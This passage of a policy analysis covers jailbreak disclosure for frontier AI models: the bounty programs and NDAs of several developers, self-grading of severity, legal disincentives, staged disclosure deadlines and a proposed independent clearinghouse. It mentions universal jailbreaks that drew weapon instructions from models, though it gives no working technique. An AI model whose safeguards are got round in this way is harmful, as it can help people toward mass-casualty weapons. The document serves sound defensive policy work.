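| OpenAI, biology | Bounty program for accepted applicants | NDA; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Jailbreaks excluded |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty program |

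Anthropic set up the hacking program after the suspension of Fable 5. Researchers who use it may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. The weapons program is older. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one round in which researchers attacked classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. The weapons program's NDA doesn't clearly allow a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

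Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure after the suspension, not to the size of the risk. Another, better reason may be that working instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them, while defenders can often learn from a hacking technique once it no longer works. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why participants can't reveal that a fixed jailbreak existed.

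They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to safely disclose a weapons jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 offers such people an email address. The rest of the policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code. In it, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith vulnerability research, but jailbreaks are outside the program's scope, so a researcher can't be sure that the promise applies.

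In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty program for safety problems. It accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. The company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a jailbreak with no fix would not qualify, however harmful it is.

OpenAI's separate biology program offered $25,000 in April for a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions without triggering moderation (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Participants signed an NDA covering every prompt, answer, finding and communication. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent, with applications open all year. This meets one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's requests, at least for biology, but participants still sign an NDA.

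In November, OpenAI increased its rewards for flaws in its software. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A universal biology jailbreak therefore pays more than most critical software flaws but much less than the worst ones.

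Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these options, they found no way to describe a jailbreak's method or track a report. So a user can flag one bad answer but can't explain that the same trick would produce hundreds of others.

Researchers can also enter contests run by someone other than the developers. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contests allow comparisons between models under the same rules, but they don't replace a reporting channel for someone who discovers a dangerous jailbreak during other work.

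### Does self-grading understate severity?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that it does, mainly because of incentives. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They also grade researchers' reports using criteria the researchers usually can't see. If a researcher thinks a grade is too low, the NDA prevents them from asking another developer or a government for a second opinion.

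Their clearest example of a neglected report comes from Barton-Cooper, who emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI's silence is alarming, but the company may have read the report and acted on it without replying. Even if it ignored the report, that is evidence of a poor process for handling reports rather than a biased grading system. Nine months later, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the company's newer Grok 4.5, so any action the company took had not made its safeguards strong.

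Evidence from ordinary software suggests that self-grading can work. Oracle's ratings of flaws in its own products almost always matched those of analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database. But Oracle publishes its ratings and outsiders check them, while a jailbreak grade under an NDA is neither public nor checked by outsiders. Publishing jailbreak grades and the reasons for them might therefore do as much good as having an independent body assign them.

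If developers allowed it, a simple and direct test would be to have independent specialists grade a random sample of reports without seeing the developer's grades. Suppose the developer rated 10 of 100 reports as high severity, and the specialists rated 17 others as high and two of those 10 as lower. Random disagreement should produce a more even split, so this result would suggest that either the developer was systematically lenient or the specialists were systematically harsh. Comparing several developers' reports could help distinguish these explanations.

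In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish grading criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer could overrule that expert only with approval from its leadership. Developers could still be wrong, but published totals would show how often they overruled the expert.

### The developers' reasons for secrecy

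Attackers can copy a published jailbreak before the developer has a filter in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument for secrecy before a repair, but they object to NDAs that continue afterwards. They would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then.

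Independent grading creates risks of its own. Judging whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge that few people have and that could be misused. Attackers might also use detailed public criteria to learn which parts of an answer matter most. An organization that collected working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and thieves.

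These problems justify keeping the group of graders small, but the graders don't have to work for the developer. Government laboratories and biosecurity specialists already handle such information. The public criteria could describe how much help an answer must give, such as solving a problem that stops most trained biologists, and leave the technical details in a restricted annex.

Google instead objects to disclosure programs on the grounds that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. A slow repair is a poor reason to refuse detailed reports. Even if engineers can't remove a weakness, they can search the logs for people using it, restrict the affected capability or warn other developers. A program would disappoint people if it promised a quick repair for every jailbreak. Google could also receive more variants than it could examine, but limiting which subjects and levels of harm qualify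 would keep the number of reports manageable.

Poor reporting channels also create security risks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a researcher with no legitimate, well-paid outlet may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Other researchers publish their findings on social media out of frustration. Skilled people may also avoid the official programs. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, one commenter interested in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

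### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company that accepts a flaw is supposed to record the remaining risk. If someone later uses the flaw to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can ask for that record and use it to argue that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

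Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sees a 1 percent chance of a $500 million lawsuit over a jailbreak, and thinks a written record of the jailbreak would raise its chance of losing from 30 to 50 percent. On average, the record would cost the developer $1 million. Its benefits, such as a faster response if attackers start using the jailbreak, would go mostly to other people.

It is hard to tell how often this reasoning affects what companies do. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm from their most advanced models. OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism, and Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. The episode shows that at least one developer takes liability seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone left a jailbreak report unanswered for legal reasons, which Barton-Cooper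 and Gleave offer only as a possibility.

Ignoring reports is also legally risky. The researcher keeps a copy, and an automated reply proves the message arrived. A court might think worse of a company that refused to read a warning than of one that investigated it, wrote down its reasons and made a defensible mistake. The incentive to avoid records is probably stronger for flaws a company's own staff discover, because no outsider can prove the company knew.

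Sharing records creates similar worries. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress in June 2026, Frontier Model Forum head Chris Meserole asked for clearer rules on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also advised against sharing arrangements that accidentally create a legal duty to report an incident. A company that fears such a duty may share less.

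Lawmakers could reduce these fears by limiting how plaintiffs may use a report that a company made promptly and honestly. But broad protection would remove a reason to fix flaws. A narrower rule could protect recording and sharing a flaw, while leaving the company liable if it was unreasonable to accept the flaw.

Researchers also have legal worries, because testing a model for harmful answers can violate its terms of use, and a promise of legal protection may not cover jailbreaks. A developer can solve this problem on its own by stating explicitly that good-faith jailbreak research is covered.

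### When the deadline passes and there is no fix

In software, a disclosure deadline sets how long the person who finds a flaw keeps it private while the vendor prepares a patch. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and publication lets customers protect themselves if the patch is late.

When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It makes exceptions for compelling security reasons. Its bug bounty policy sets no comparable deadline for researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems. They must wait for the company's written confirmation before disclosing even that a flaw exists.

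A disclosure deadline can't get a jailbreak fixed if nobody knows how to fix it. Publishing the prompt after 30 days would help attackers, and most potential victims couldn't use it to protect themselves. But if the embargo lasts until there is a fix, it may never end, and other developers, governments and business customers would make decisions about the model without knowing about the flaw.

The way out is to stop treating disclosure as a single event. CERT/CC did this in 2020 with its note on neural network classifiers, which described the weakness and partial defenses although no patch existed. For a jailbreak, the stages might be:

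| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as someone confirms the jailbreak | The developer, other developers with affected models, and a government testing body | The full technique |
| After 30 days, with or without a fix | The public | Affected models, type of harm, severity, and whether safeguards reduce the risk |
| When secrecy no longer protects anyone | Researchers, then the public | How the technique worked, without the harmful answers |

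The second stage puts pressure on the developer only if it happens on a fixed date. The deadline can't force a repair, but a company that must soon announce a severe, unfixed jailbreak has to decide whether it can defend keeping the model online.

Even a short public notice can reveal too much. The technique Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 was so simple that a one-sentence description was enough to reproduce it. In such cases, the notice should name only the model and the type of harm until a filter is ready. Attackers would still learn where to look, but knowing that another jailbreak exists helps them little when testers keep finding jailbreaks in most leading models.

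The final stage could begin when the developer blocks the technique and its close variants, or retires every vulnerable version of the model. It could also begin when someone else publishes the technique, or when newer tools offer the same help freely, so that the jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything extra. With hacking, this last change can happen within months.

The developer of an open-weight model can't block a jailbreak technique in existing copies or retire those copies. If the jailbreak helps with mass-casualty weapons, an indefinite embargo on the technique might be reasonable. Someone other than the developer should review the embargo every year, because a company will rarely choose to end one that benefits it.

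### Who could run a shared system

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, someone has to receive the report, grade it, notify every affected developer and publish statistics. No organization does all four.

The idea of a common system for AI flaws is older than the dispute over Fable 5. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programs with legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. Anthropic's hacking program adopts part of the disclosure proposal for one kind of jailbreak. Shared infrastructure is the hardest of the three proposals because it requires competitors to cooperate.

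The Frontier Model Forum has the most established arrangement. All its member firms signed an agreement to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols under the agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

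The update contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members shared or whether anyone blocked an attack as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no further progress update by September 2026. SpaceXAI isn't a member, although the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Independent researchers also have no way to submit a jailbreak through the agreement.

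Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, in July 2026. It sends vulnerability reports directly to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs between software suppliers since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a concrete first step, but they describe the project as early-stage and give no figures for its use. CERT/CC's experience with suppliers is valuable, but FLARE-AI depends on AI developers choosing to respond.

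Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would verify researchers' identities, grade their reports with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After giving developers a limited time to respond, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers supply. The clearinghouse has not yet been set up. Its funding could make it reluctant to offend the largest contributors, unless they committed the money several years in advance.

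A standards body such as OWASP, which is already drafting a scoring system for AI flaws, could write the grading rules. But someone would still have to receive the reports and apply the rules to dangerous material.

| | Takes reports from | Grading | Notice to other developers | Public statistics | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Proposed a rating system in November 2026 | Yes, to members | None on sharing | Members have exchanged jailbreak collections |
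| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Outside researchers | Not its main purpose | Through CERT/CC | Not its main purpose | Early stage |
| Independent clearinghouse | Verified researchers and users | Yes, using common criteria | Yes, to all affected | Yes, for each model | Proposal only |
| OWASP-type body | Nobody | Writes the rules | No | No | Draft scoring system |

Meserole argued in his testimony that policymakers should strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He also warned that too much information could bury the most important reports. These are good reasons to let the Forum handle urgent warnings between its members, who already have the legal agreements and secure systems. They don't justify having the Forum grade jailbreaks or produce public statistics, because its members would be judging themselves.

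The quickest workable arrangement would probably divide the tasks. FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could receive outsiders' reports, and the Forum could pass urgent ones to its members. A small group of specialists, independent of the developers, could grade a sample using OWASP's or the Forum's criteria. CERT/CC would still have to contact companies outside the Forum directly, and developers would not be obliged to answer.

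Whoever publishes the statistics will have to account for jailbreaks that remain unfixed when reporting repair times. Suppose a developer receives ten serious reports, blocks eight of the jailbreaks after an average of five days, and still hasn't blocked the other two after 300 days. If the statistics cover only completed repairs, the average is five days and leaves out the two jailbreaks that most need attention. Publishing the share of reports still open after 90 days, in this case 20 percent, would keep them visible.
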